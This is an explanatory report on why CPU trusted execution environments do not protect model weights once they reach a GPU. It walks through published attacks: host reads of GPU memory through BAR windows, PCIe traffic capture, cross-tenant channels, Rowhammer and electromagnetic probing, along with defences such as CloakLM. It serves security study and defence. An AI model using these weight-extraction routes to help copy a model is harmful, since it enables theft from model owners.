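# Protecting AI Model Weights During Inference: Why CPU Trusted Execution Environments Are Not Enough and How the Boundary Is Extended to Accelerators

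## What does a CPU trusted execution environment protect, and where do a model's weights sit during inference?

A trained large language model is a file of numbers called weights, and a computer that holds the weights can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. During inference, the model takes in text and generates new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This often happens on computers that the model's owner does not control, such as when a developer rents capacity from a cloud provider or licenses the model to a customer with its own data centre.

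A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. CPU makers have offered TEEs since the mid-2010s. Large models, however, mostly run on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic with their own memory. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). How well a CPU TEE keeps weights secret therefore depends on how much of their time in use they spend in the CPU's memory, and on a GPU server they may be there for only seconds.

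Weights are worth stealing partly because they are expensive to make. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars, none of which a thief has to pay. A thief can also run the model without the owner's filters on harmful requests, usage logs or power to close an account, because these belong to the owner's service and not to the file. Refusals that the model learned in training remain in the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. A model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fits on a cheap USB stick, and the owner cannot recall a copy once it has been taken.

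### The operator as adversary

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. The customer's virtual machine is called the guest, and the cloud operator's software on the same hardware is called the host. The central part of the host is the hypervisor, the program that creates guests, allocates memory to them and decides when each one runs.

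On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and write any part of the host's memory, choose which physical memory backs a guest's memory, pause or snapshot the guest, inject interrupts, and control the guest's devices (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Disk and network encryption do not protect data during computation, because the processor needs it in plaintext. During unprotected inference, the weights are therefore in plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips, where a privileged party can read them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

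A cloud customer's data can be exposed even if the operator is honest. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an introduction to AMD's technology, mentions bugs in the provider's software, a malicious insider and a stray crash dump, any of which could expose the data without leaving a trace. Cloud companies address these risks with background checks and access audits, but customers must still trust the provider's conduct. A TEE replaces part of that trust with hardware that blocks access to the data.

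It is less clear how well a TEE resists an operator with physical access to the machine, and the two leading designs differ on this. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes a threat model in which the adversary may probe the machine's buses, but it excludes fault injection and power analysis, and TDX does not defend against someone who physically restores old memory contents. AMD's narrower threat model covers a technician who steals a memory module, since the module holds only ciphertext. But Asad and colleagues explain that AMD assumes the company housing the running machine will not probe the memory bus, even though it treats the same company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor. This assumption matters to a model owner who wants protection from the cloud company itself.

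Some threats lie outside both models. The operator can always switch the machine off, though this leaks no data. Side channels, such as timing and cache use, can still reveal data indirectly. Bugs in the guest's own software also remain a risk. If a bug in the program that serves the model lets a remote user read the program's memory, the hardware will decrypt the weights for that program as usual, and the user can obtain them.

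### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

CPU makers have built TEEs around two units of protection. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protects part of a single program. The developer places the sensitive code and data in an enclave, a region of encrypted memory that only authorised code can enter. Everything else on the machine, including the operating system, stays outside, so very little software has to be trustworthy. But ordinary programs rely on the operating system for tasks such as opening files and starting threads, so the developer must either split the program by hand or run it on a library operating system such as Gramine, a thin layer that intercepts the program's requests to the operating system and handles them safely.

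Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine instead. This machine, called a confidential VM, runs inside a CPU TEE, and its private memory is encrypted with a key that the host does not hold. Existing software runs in it largely unchanged, but the owner also has to trust a complete guest operating system and its services. Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models on CPUs under both SGX and TDX. They found TDX considerably easier for complex workloads, although it left the user to handle some tasks that Gramine does automatically, such as encrypting the disk.

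Hardware makers have mostly made the choice of design for models on GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs works only with a confidential VM. TDX and SEV-SNP, which provide confidential VMs, are therefore the designs that matter most for weights in a data centre.

### How a confidential VM keeps the host out

To protect a confidential VM, the processor generates a new encryption key for that VM alone when the host launches it. On AMD chips, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate controller on the CPU die, draws the key from a hardware random number generator and loads it into a slot in the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic to main memory. The hypervisor chooses the slot number, so it can still manage VMs, but it never handles the key. On Intel chips, the hypervisor similarly chooses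 an unused key number, and a module of Intel-signed software instructs the processor to create the key for that number.

The encryption engine is in the same memory controller. It encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so the data is in plaintext only inside the CPU package, in the cores and caches. The engine also uses the physical address in the encryption, so the same block of weights produces different ciphertexts at two addresses, and a host gains nothing by copying encrypted blocks from one address to another.

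Encryption alone does not stop the host from tampering with a guest's memory, because the host still controls the page tables that map the guest's addresses to physical memory. The host cannot read a page, but it could substitute another page or restore old contents. SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page and the guest address where it belongs. If a guest has stored a secret at address A, the host can assign a second page to the guest for that address and point the page tables to it. But the instruction that assigns a page always clears a "validated" mark, which only the guest can set again. When the guest next reads address A, the processor finds the mark missing and raises an exception, and a correctly written guest stops.

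TDX provides part of the same protection with an ownership bit for each 64-byte line of memory. If software outside the protected mode tries to read a line that belongs to a confidential VM, the memory controller returns zeros.

The model's owner needs evidence that the cloud provider has turned these protections on, and attestation provides it. The processor computes a hash of the software the guest started with, adds its own firmware versions, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacture. The owner remotely checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. A match proves which software started on which kind of hardware, but it does not prove that the software is free of vulnerabilities. A program with a back door still passes if it is the program the owner expected.

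### From the disk to the accelerator

The earlier model of 8 billion weights occupies 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in its study of the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

The weights file starts on an encrypted disk, where the operator can copy it but not read it. To open the disk, the confidential VM sends its attestation report to a key server controlled by the owner, which releases the disk key if the report passes. The VM then reads the file and decrypts it into its private memory. The CPU's protection is sufficient up to this point, because the weights are encrypted with the owner's key on disk and with the VM's key in main memory, and are unencrypted only inside the CPU package.

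The weights can stay inside a CPU TEE during inference, as Chrapek and colleagues showed with models of up to 70 billion weights. But a GPU runs inference much faster, and to use one the guest has to send the weights over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices.

Data crosses PCIe in two ways. A base address register (BAR) defines a window in the CPU's address space, and any CPU read or write within that window reaches a register or memory on the device. These windows suit control operations. For example, Asad and Grunseid used BAR0 to switch their GPUs' confidential mode on and off. Bulk data usually moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device itself reads or writes main memory so that the CPU doesn't have to copy the data. By default, the GPU cannot access a confidential VM's private memory, so the weights pass through a staging buffer in shared memory.

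Moving the weights from main memory to the GPU takes only seconds. Kabakibo and colleagues measured nearly five seconds to load a model of 16 billion weights onto an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. The model files were already in main memory, and the test apparently did not use any confidential mode. Loading time grew linearly with model size, which suggests two or three seconds for the 16 GB example.

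The weights end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the GPU. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, shows how a 40 GB GPU's memory is divided while it serves a model with 13 billion weights. About 65% holds the weights, which stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs. Close to 30% holds the key-value cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for each request, which grows with every token and is discarded when the request ends. The 16 GB example model would fill a fifth of an 80 GB H100's memory and leave the rest for this cache.

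In a dense model, every weight takes part in every token. The GPU's on-chip memory is far too small to hold all 16 GB, so the GPU reads the full set of weights from HBM again, layer by layer, for each new token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) attributes 90% to 99% of memory traffic in typical workloads to the weights when the GPU serves a small or moderate number of requests at a time. Kwon and colleagues add that requests served together in a batch share a single pass over the weights, which reduces the memory traffic per user but does not eliminate the pass.

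This traffic sets the speed limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the upper bound for a single stream of text as

T_max ≈ B / S,

where T_max is the number of tokens per second, B the memory bandwidth and S the size of the weights. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, so for 16 GB the bound is about 209 tokens per second, or one complete reading of the weights every 4.8 milliseconds. Real systems are slower. In tests with models of 7 to 8 billion weights, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, and traced the shortfall to the time the CPU takes to launch each operation on the GPU. At that rate a full reading takes around 18 milliseconds, and the GPU still goes through the entire model more than fifty times a second.

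The guest can discard its copy of the weights after loading. The copy in HBM remains for as long as the owner offers the model, which may be hours or months. Gu and colleagues note that this copy must be in plaintext for the GPU to compute with it.

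## Why does CPU protection stop short of GPU memory?

A confidential VM's encryption covers only memory that the CPU manages. The GPU has its own memory and its own circuits for reading it, and none of the CPU's protection applies there. On a GPU without a confidential mode, the weights are exposed in HBM and at two points on the way to it.

### The reach of the memory controller

The encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller works only on requests that pass through that controller. HBM connects to separate controllers on the GPU, so when the GPU reads a layer of weights, the request never reaches the CPU, and the CPU's engine cannot encrypt or decrypt the data. The GPU also has no copy of the VM's key.

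The CPU can also reach GPU memory through a BAR window, but the encryption engine does not cover this path either. The processor sends writes for ordinary addresses to the memory controller, but sends writes for addresses in a BAR window over PCIe. A guest that wrote a weight into such a window would therefore send it in plaintext. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* classifies the register windows of virtual devices as memory that the guest shares with the hypervisor.

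When a guest copies data from an encrypted private page, the copy has the same protection only if its destination is also private memory.

### Why the CPU refuses access to devices

In principle, a GPU could fetch weights from private memory by DMA. Its request would enter the CPU from PCIe and pass through the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that translates the request's address and checks whether the device may use it. The request would then reach the same memory controller that serves the CPU cores, and the engine there could decrypt the data.

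In older encrypted VMs, which trust the hypervisor, the hypervisor puts the number of the VM's key into the page tables used for DMA. Devices can then use the encrypted memory without any change to their hardware or drivers (Intel, 2022). TDX prevents this by reserving a set of key numbers for confidential VMs and letting only Intel's own module program them. SEV-SNP also prevents it. The IOMMU checks device requests against the Reverse Map Table, and the hardware treats every device access as if host software had made it (AMD, 2023). Arm's *What are bounce buffers?* gives the same rule for Realms, Arm's confidential VMs.

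CPU makers deliberately denied devices access to private memory because the host controls the devices. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, an adversary may replace a GPU's firmware, move the GPU from one confidential VM to another, or remove it from the machine. *The VIRTIO Lessons* (Tsirkin and Hajnoczi, 2023) points out that a device with unrestricted DMA can read or corrupt a machine's memory. If the CPU decrypted private memory for any device, an operator could plug in a purpose-built card and copy the guest's entire memory without breaking any encryption. Intel's introduction to TDX lists devices among the things a customer does not have to trust, along with the cloud platform's firmware, software and operators.

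The first confidential VMs lacked the hardware to admit only trustworthy devices. The CPU would have had to identify the device that sent each request, but one device can impersonate another on an unprotected PCIe link. It would also have had to rely on the settings of the IOMMU, which the hypervisor controls. *Exploring I/O Support for Virtualization-Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022) places both the IOMMU and the physical link outside the part of the system that a guest can trust. Newer server processors can admit devices that the guest has checked. AMD lists this feature for its EPYC 9005 line, and *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* (AnandP) reports hardware support on many Xeon 6 processors.

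### The staging buffer

Devices cannot access private memory, so the guest has to put the staging buffer in shared memory. All of a TDX guest's memory starts out private, and the guest chooses which pages to share by setting a bit in its page tables. When Linux boots in the guest, it converts one region to shared memory and uses it as the staging buffer for most DMA. To send a page to a device, a driver calls the kernel to prepare the transfer. The kernel copies the page from private memory into the staging buffer, and the device reads the copy. Incoming data takes the same route in reverse. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi note that existing drivers need no changes, because they already request transfers through the kernel.

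The GPU must be able to access the buffer, and the CPU gives devices no more access than it gives the host. The hypervisor can therefore also access any page that the GPU can read. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the hypervisor entirely controls the contents of shared memory, and tells developers never to keep sensitive data there.

### Disks, network cards and GPUs

For a disk or a network card, the guest can solve this problem by encrypting the data before copying it to the staging buffer. Linux Unified Key Setup (LUKS) does this for disks, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, does it for network traffic. Neither device needs the plaintext, because the disk only stores the data and returns it to the guest, which has the key, and the network card only forwards it to a remote computer that shares a key with the guest. Either device could still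 alter or lose the data, so Tsirkin and Hajnoczi recommend pairing disk encryption with an integrity check that reveals tampering.

The same method fails for a GPU because the GPU has to do arithmetic with the data. Suppose one weight is 0.5. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for AI models, its bits are 0011111100000000. A typical cipher flips each bit where a secret pattern, such as 1000110101010010, has a 1. The result is 1011001001010010, which a GPU would read as about −0.000000012. Multiplying an input by that number gives a meaningless product, and nearly every other weight in the model would be similarly wrong. Some special forms of encryption allow arithmetic on ciphertext, but LUKS and TLS do not use them.

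The GPU therefore has to be able to decrypt the data. Intel says that a guest that protects its data with software encryption still cannot hand computation directly to a GPU, even one it trusts. The GPU would need to share a key with the guest and decrypt the data as it arrives. AMD likewise says that a GPU or machine-learning accelerator must take part in the protection protocol because it processes plaintext, whereas encrypted storage and network traffic need no extra support from the device. Even in the H100's confidential mode, according to NVIDIA, the compute engines run plaintext code on plaintext data in GPU memory.

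### One tensor's path to an ordinary GPU

A model's weights are stored in arrays called tensors. Suppose one tensor in the 16 GB example model is a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. It takes up 34 megabytes, 0.2% of the model. The operator attaches an ordinary GPU to the owner's confidential VM. AMD explains that SEV-SNP allows this but limits the device to the guest's shared memory. The guest then loads the tensor onto the GPU in a form the GPU can use.

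| Where the tensor is | State | Who can read it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk | Ciphertext | Only the guest; the operator can copy the ciphertext | The guest uses the disk key that the owner released |
| Private memory of the VM | Ciphertext in the memory chips, plaintext inside the CPU package | Only the guest | The CPU refuses reads by the host and DMA by devices |
| Staging buffer | Plaintext | Hypervisor and host administrators | Ordinary reads of shared memory |
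| PCIe link | Plaintext | Anyone who can tap the link or control a switch on it | An interposer or a compromised PCIe switch |
| HBM on the GPU | Plaintext | Hypervisor and host administrators | Reads through a BAR window |

The tensor is in the staging buffer only briefly, since 34 megabytes take around five milliseconds to reach the GPU at the loading speed that Kabakibo and colleagues measured. But the hypervisor controls when the guest runs, so it could pause the guest partway through a copy, save the buffer's contents and let the guest continue. By repeating this, it could collect the whole model.

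Reading the PCIe link requires physical access to the machine or control of a component on the path. An interposer in the slot could record the weights as they pass, without help from the host's software. But the attacker would have to be recording when the model loads, because the weights do not cross PCIe again.

An attacker has much more time to read the weights from HBM, because they stay there as long as the model is loaded. When a hypervisor assigns a GPU to a guest, it maps the GPU's BAR windows into the guest's address space, but this does not stop the host from using them too. If host software reads an address in a window that covers device memory, the CPU sends the request over PCIe and the GPU returns the bytes at the corresponding location. The host does not need the VM's key, since the GPU's copy is in plaintext. One pass through memory is enough to copy all the weights, although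 the attacker still has to assemble the bytes into a working model.

Gu and colleagues state that, with confidential mode off, host administrators can freely read and change both the GPU's control registers and its memory through BARs. They tested register access on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte window of BAR0 four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, some 330,000 (roughly 8%) returned non-zero values. They did not report trying to copy weights from device memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode includes a firewall against this kind of access, which suggests that the company considers such copying possible.

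Users' data is exposed in the same way. Prompts pass through the same staging buffer, and the key-value cache derived from them is stored in HBM with the weights. The host can write to GPU memory as well as read it, so it could also change the weights and alter the model's answers.

### Partial remedies

Encrypting the weight file protects it on disk and during delivery to the data centre, but these gaps remain once the guest decrypts it for the GPU. The guest could instead send the tensor as ciphertext and have a small GPU program decrypt it. But the program needs the key, and on an ordinary GPU the key would pass through the same staging buffer as the weights and normally end up in the same readable memory. The guest and the GPU could agree on a key without sending it, as a browser and a website do. The GPU would still need somewhere to keep its secret out of the host's reach, and the guest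 would need proof that it was dealing with a real GPU rather than an imitation run by the host.

Encrypting the PCIe link protects the tensor only while it travels between the CPU and the GPU. Under the PCIe standard for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), only the GPU and the root port, where PCIe enters the CPU, hold the keys to the traffic between them. AMD says that switches, physical attackers and malicious devices on the link can then read only ciphertext, and that any change they make is detectable. An interposer could no longer record the tensor. But the staging buffer comes before the encrypted link and remains in plaintext. The host can also still read the tensor through a BAR, because link encryption alone does not separate the host's requests from the guest's. The root port would encrypt the host's request, and the GPU would decrypt it and send back the tensor. As Wu explains,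 the companion standard TDISP adds a bit to each packet to mark trusted requests, but this helps only if the device checks the bit and refuses unmarked requests.

The guest can also run the GPU driver inside the confidential VM. The host then cannot read the driver's private data or alter its code in memory, and the model owner does not have to trust a driver written or modified by the operator. But the driver controls the GPU through registers and shared memory, and AMD notes that host software can see all of this traffic unless the guest and the device have a protocol to protect it. On an ordinary GPU, the driver also cannot block the host's access to the BAR windows.

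Running the driver in the guest is also risky, because the driver has to process data that the host can manipulate. Intel's security specification for Linux guests says that TDX protects a guest's memory and registers but cannot stop attacks through shared memory. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, explains that the host can send malformed input, and a driver that handles it badly may give the host control of the guest's kernel. The host could then read the weights in private memory. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi report that several developers had to add input checks to Linux's drivers for VIRTIO, a standard family of virtual devices, because the drivers had originally trusted all input from the device. One of these fixes handles a disk whose configuration indicates support for multiple request queues but lists the number of queues as zero.

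Letting an ordinary GPU read private memory directly would remove the staging buffer but make the guest less secure. The tensor would still be readable in HBM. The host can also change the GPU's control registers, so it could try to make the GPU fetch other private pages, such as those holding encryption keys, and then read them through a BAR window. Blocking DMA to private memory limits the loss to what the guest sends to the GPU, which on an inference server includes all the weights.

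## How can someone who reads GPU memory or its link recover the weights?

On an ordinary GPU, an attacker can copy the weights as plaintext from HBM or record them as they cross PCIe. Both methods yield bytes with no file names or labels. To run the model, the attacker still has to work out where each tensor begins, what shape it has and which layer it belongs to. The way serving software arranges the weights usually makes this possible.

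### Why raw bytes are enough

Programs on a GPU refer to memory by virtual addresses, which page tables translate into physical locations. Someone who copies the memory from outside gets the bytes in physical order, with no indication of which tensor they belong to. If the software scattered each tensor across memory, the pieces of different tensors would be mixed together in the copy.

Inference software keeps tensors together in memory for speed. vLLM lets PyTorch, a machine-learning library, manage GPU memory. PyTorch reserves large blocks and fills them as it loads the model, so the tensors sit in memory in roughly the order the model uses them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) found that 91% of virtual address ranges also occupied an unbroken stretch of physical memory for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, and 96% did for a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion.

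The tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights from the earlier example fills exactly 16 of the GPU's memory pages, which hold about 2.1 million bytes each. Normally those pages are consecutive, and the next tensor starts right after them. An attacker who knows the sizes of the model's tensors can therefore split the bytes into tensors. The sizes are often public, since a company that fine-tunes a Llama model usually keeps Llama's architecture. If the sizes are unknown, the attacker can look for repetition, because most layers of a language model contain the same set of shapes. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, consecutive layers began at evenly spaced virtual addresses.

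Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker can also copy parts of the weights at different times and combine them, because the weights do not move while the model is serving requests.

### The host administrator

The person who runs the host has the easiest access. An administrator who controls the GPU's driver can read GPU memory through a BAR window or have the device send its memory over PCIe. Neither method requires breaking into the guest.

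Jain and colleagues tested a memory-copying attack on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, which have 46 GB of memory and a PCIe 4.0 link. They report that an attacker could extract 48 GB in about 45 seconds. They then tried to rebuild Llama models from the copied bytes, assuming the attacker knew the architecture and had at least one input with its correct output to test whether a rebuilt model worked. They recovered models of up to 11 GB, equivalent to 16 of Llama's layers, in about eight hours.

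That is somewhat less than the 16 GB example, so the experiment does not cover a complete model of that size. The 45 seconds matter more to the owner than the eight hours, because the attacker needs access to the GPU only while copying and can do the rest on another computer, where the owner cannot interrupt.

Jain and colleagues credit the copying method to a paper they call TunnelS. They say it shows that a host with no part in serving the model can copy GPU memory at high speed, using idle time on the PCIe link. But the main attack in the paper they cite, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), is a slow, hidden channel between two tenants of the same GPU. A survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), also describes the work as a hidden channel of this kind.

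Zhang and colleagues built a tool on top of NVIDIA's official driver that copies a GPU's memory, and used it to study page tables. Jain and colleagues probably used the same tool. The tool is evidence that someone who controls a GPU's driver can copy its memory, but not that a host without that control can. CloakLM's extraction figures therefore apply best to an attacker who is the host administrator.

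### Another tenant

A tenant who shares a GPU with the model's owner normally cannot read the owner's memory, because the driver gives each program its own page tables. On data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature also divides the chip into instances, each with its own processors and share of memory.

Zhang and colleagues found that the division was incomplete because all MIG instances shared the last level of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent address translations. A program in one instance could fill this cache to slow memory accesses in another, and could send ones and zeros by doing so in a pattern. On an A100 rented from a commercial cloud, this channel carried about 31 kilobits per second with roughly 99.8% accuracy. It still carried 25 kilobits per second while the victim's instance was training a neural network.

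However, the channel only transmits data, so a hostile program with access to the weights must already be running in the victim's instance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide one in a machine-learning framework. Without such a program, the researchers could still identify with 100% accuracy which of six frameworks a neighbour was using, but this does not reveal the values of the weights. *PAGE404* (2026) reports similar channels between MIG instances on NVIDIA's newer GH200, through hardware and driver resources that the instances share.

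A tenant can gain much more by corrupting memory. Repeatedly accessing some rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to gain read and write access to arbitrary GPU memory, which would include another tenant's weights. The attack then took full control of the host, even with the IOMMU restricting which host memory the GPU could reach, giving the tenant the same access as the host administrator.

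CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that the attack exploits GDDR6, memory found on many graphics and workstation cards. An H100 uses HBM instead, so this result does not show that the attack would work on it. Error correction, which repairs or detects flipped bits, offers some protection but did not stop a related attack on an A6000 card in *GPUThor* (2026). One error that the hardware did not detect gave the attackers lasting access. The hardware detected another 94 errors but could not repair them. Of these, 26 were usable, though the GPU shut down the attacking program within 10 milliseconds.

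A program can also read data that an earlier program left in a GPU's memory. In LeftoverLocals, in 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf recovered a language model's responses from local memory, a small working area that some GPUs did not clear between programs. Local memory holds pieces of the current calculation and is far too small for a whole model, so the leak mainly threatens users' text. Jain and colleagues group it with attacks that depend on poor isolation between tenants or incomplete clearing of memory.

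Sharing is also less common for large models, which, as Jain and colleagues note, typically occupy whole servers. They warn that another tenant's GPU might still reach the weights over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, but they did not test such an attack.

### An observer on the PCIe link

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021) showed that recorded PCIe traffic can be enough to rebuild an entire model. In the paper's scenario, a company licenses its model to a customer, who runs it on a machine at the customer's site and wants to keep it without paying the annual fee. The machine protects the model with disk encryption and a CPU TEE such as SGX, and nobody else shares the GPU. But the customer can open the case and place a recording device between the CPU and the GPU, where the traffic is unencrypted.

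The tests covered three GeForce cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, and three image classifiers. The recording device captured the traffic while each model classified a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. The packets also had no layer labels, so the type of each layer had to be inferred from the GPU programs it ran, which differ between types. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes.

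| Model | Weights and other parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 test images, and the copies matched the originals on all three cards. The copies omitted dropout layers, which matter only in training, and counted some operations as separate layers, but neither difference changed the results.

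These models are tiny by current standards. The 8-billion-weight example has more than 500 times as many weights as VGG16, the largest of the three. Recording capacity was already a constraint in 2020, because the device could store only 4 GB of traffic in each direction. A larger version of VGG16 takes up about 500 MB, but the traffic sent to the GPU slightly exceeded 4 GB because PCIe and the GPU add a great deal of other data. With the same overhead, a 16 GB model would generate about 128 GB of traffic. Zhu and colleagues mention a device with a 64 GB buffer and suggest combining several partial recordings, but they did not test this. The overhead for a language model may also be quite different, so the size of the recording makes the attack harder in practice but does not prove that it would fail.

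An observer who starts recording after the model has loaded also needs a restart. A customer who owns the machine can restart it at will, but a technician in a cloud data centre may have to wait for a restart or cause a crash.

Zhu and colleagues considered encrypting the link as a defence, but ordinary GPUs at the time had no circuits for it. They thought disguising the commands and data would make the attack harder but not prevent it.

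### Physical access to the board

An attacker who can open the machine may also probe the circuit board or measure signals from the chip. Jain and colleagues argue that this attacker could read HBM directly, but did not try it. The connections to HBM run inside the GPU's package, which makes them harder to reach than the wires to separate memory chips on a graphics card.

An observer can learn a model's structure without reading any data. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), later known as DeepSniffer, Hu, Liang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could see only the addresses and timing of memory accesses and the sizes of transfers over PCIe, all of which remain visible when the data is encrypted. Using only the timing and volume of accesses, they misidentified about 30% of GPU operations, because some kinds of layer produce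 very similar traffic. They improved on this by considering which layers normally follow one another, much as speech recognition uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one.

Hu and colleagues recovered the model's architecture (its layers, their dimensions and the connections between them) but not its weights. They used the architecture to design inputs that would fool the model, which raised the success rate of these attacks from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%. The architecture alone is much less useful to a thief who wants a working copy, because it is often public anyway and training new weights for it would cost about as much as training the original model. But recovering it does supply the knowledge that Jain and colleagues gave their attacker in advance.

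Electromagnetic measurements can reveal the weights themselves. During inference, a GPU multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products in steps, and each step gives off a faint signal that depends on the numbers involved. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) placed a probe near the processor and compared the signals with those expected from each possible value of a weight. Encrypting memory or PCIe traffic would not prevent this, because the signal comes from the arithmetic.

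Horvath and colleagues tested two small NVIDIA computers for devices such as cameras and drones, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. The attacker had to know the architecture, and in some cases also had to choose the inputs. Recording the signals took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, followed by a day or two of processing. Each weight then took five to six minutes to recover. They demonstrated the method only on filters in the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier. A data-centre GPU performs far more operations at once, which would probably make the signals harder to separate. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

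### Scrambling the layout

Raw copies of memory are useful to an attacker because the weights are laid out in an orderly way. CloakLM, a software defence, randomises this layout without encrypting the weights. It loads the layers in random order and scatters each tensor's pages across physical memory. The page tables record where the pages are, so the model runs as before. CloakLM can also move the pages again while the model is in service and fill spare PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over the same link.

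Scattering reduced the share of unbroken address ranges from 91% to 2.4% for the Llama model and from 96% to 1.6% for the Qwen model. The 16 pages of the example tensor can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and the whole 16 GB model has about 7,600 pages. Under the same eight-hour limit, Jain and colleagues' reconstruction attack failed even on 64 MB models. Moving the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds and did not measurably slow individual inference steps. The extra PCIe traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte and increased the time needed to extract 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which is still short for a model that may stay in memory for months.

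The PCIe experiment was less direct because Jain and colleagues had no recording hardware. They logged transfers in software and simulated the packets that a device would have seen. Without the defence, they perfectly rebuilt a small image classifier with two possible answers. When the defence shuffled the layers, the copy's accuracy dropped from about 0.9 to 0.5, the same as guessing. They did not show either the attack or the defence on a language model's PCIe traffic, and they measured the scattering of pages only for the two models that ran on a single GPU.

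A more serious limit for a model owner who fears the cloud operator is that CloakLM assumes the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. A hostile administrator could read the page tables and put the pages back in order, and Jain and colleagues accept that this would defeat the defence.

Zhang and colleagues found the page tables of every running program when they copied a GPU's memory, so the stolen copy may include them too. An attacker with a complete copy might then be able to undo the scattering of pages, although the layers would still be in random order. The reconstruction attack in the CloakLM experiments grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders, so its failure does not show how well the defence would work against someone who used the page tables. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, not to keep the weights secret.

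### How long a copy takes

The minimum time to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the link. For 16 GB and a PCIe 4.0 link with a nominal rate of 32 GB per second, this is

t = 16 / 32 = 0.5 seconds.

Real transfers are slower. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling AI agents' work across GPUs, gives 25 GB per second as a typical sustained rate on A100 servers. The table applies this rate and those from the experiments above to the same 16 GB model.

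| Method | Rate | Time for 16 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0, nominal rate | 32 GB per second | 0.5 seconds |
| PCIe 4.0, sustained rate in practice | 25 GB per second | 0.64 seconds |
| Memory copy, Jain and colleagues | About 1.1 GB per second | 15 seconds |
| The same copy with CloakLM's extra traffic | Less than 0.1 GB per second | More than 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Hidden channel between MIG instances | 31 kilobits per second | 48 days |
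| Electromagnetic measurement | One weight every 6 minutes | About 91,000 years |

Jain and colleagues' copy used only about 3% of the link's nominal capacity, so a better tool might be considerably faster. Even at their rate, a host administrator could finish before most owners would notice. To use the hidden channel, a hostile program would have to run undetected for seven weeks. The electromagnetic figure is for a single computer analysing the recordings of all 8 billion weights. The work is easy to divide, and 100,000 computers could finish it in about a year, but only if the method worked on a large model at all.

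These results all come from researchers' experiments. Jain and colleagues argue that the threat is practical, citing other research and a back door in XZ Utils, a common compression program, but they do not mention an actual theft of weights from GPU memory or a PCIe link. Such thefts may still be on public record, and some could go unnoticed because a device that passively records PCIe traffic leaves no trace in the machine's logs.

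## Can the weights be protected without trusting the accelerator?

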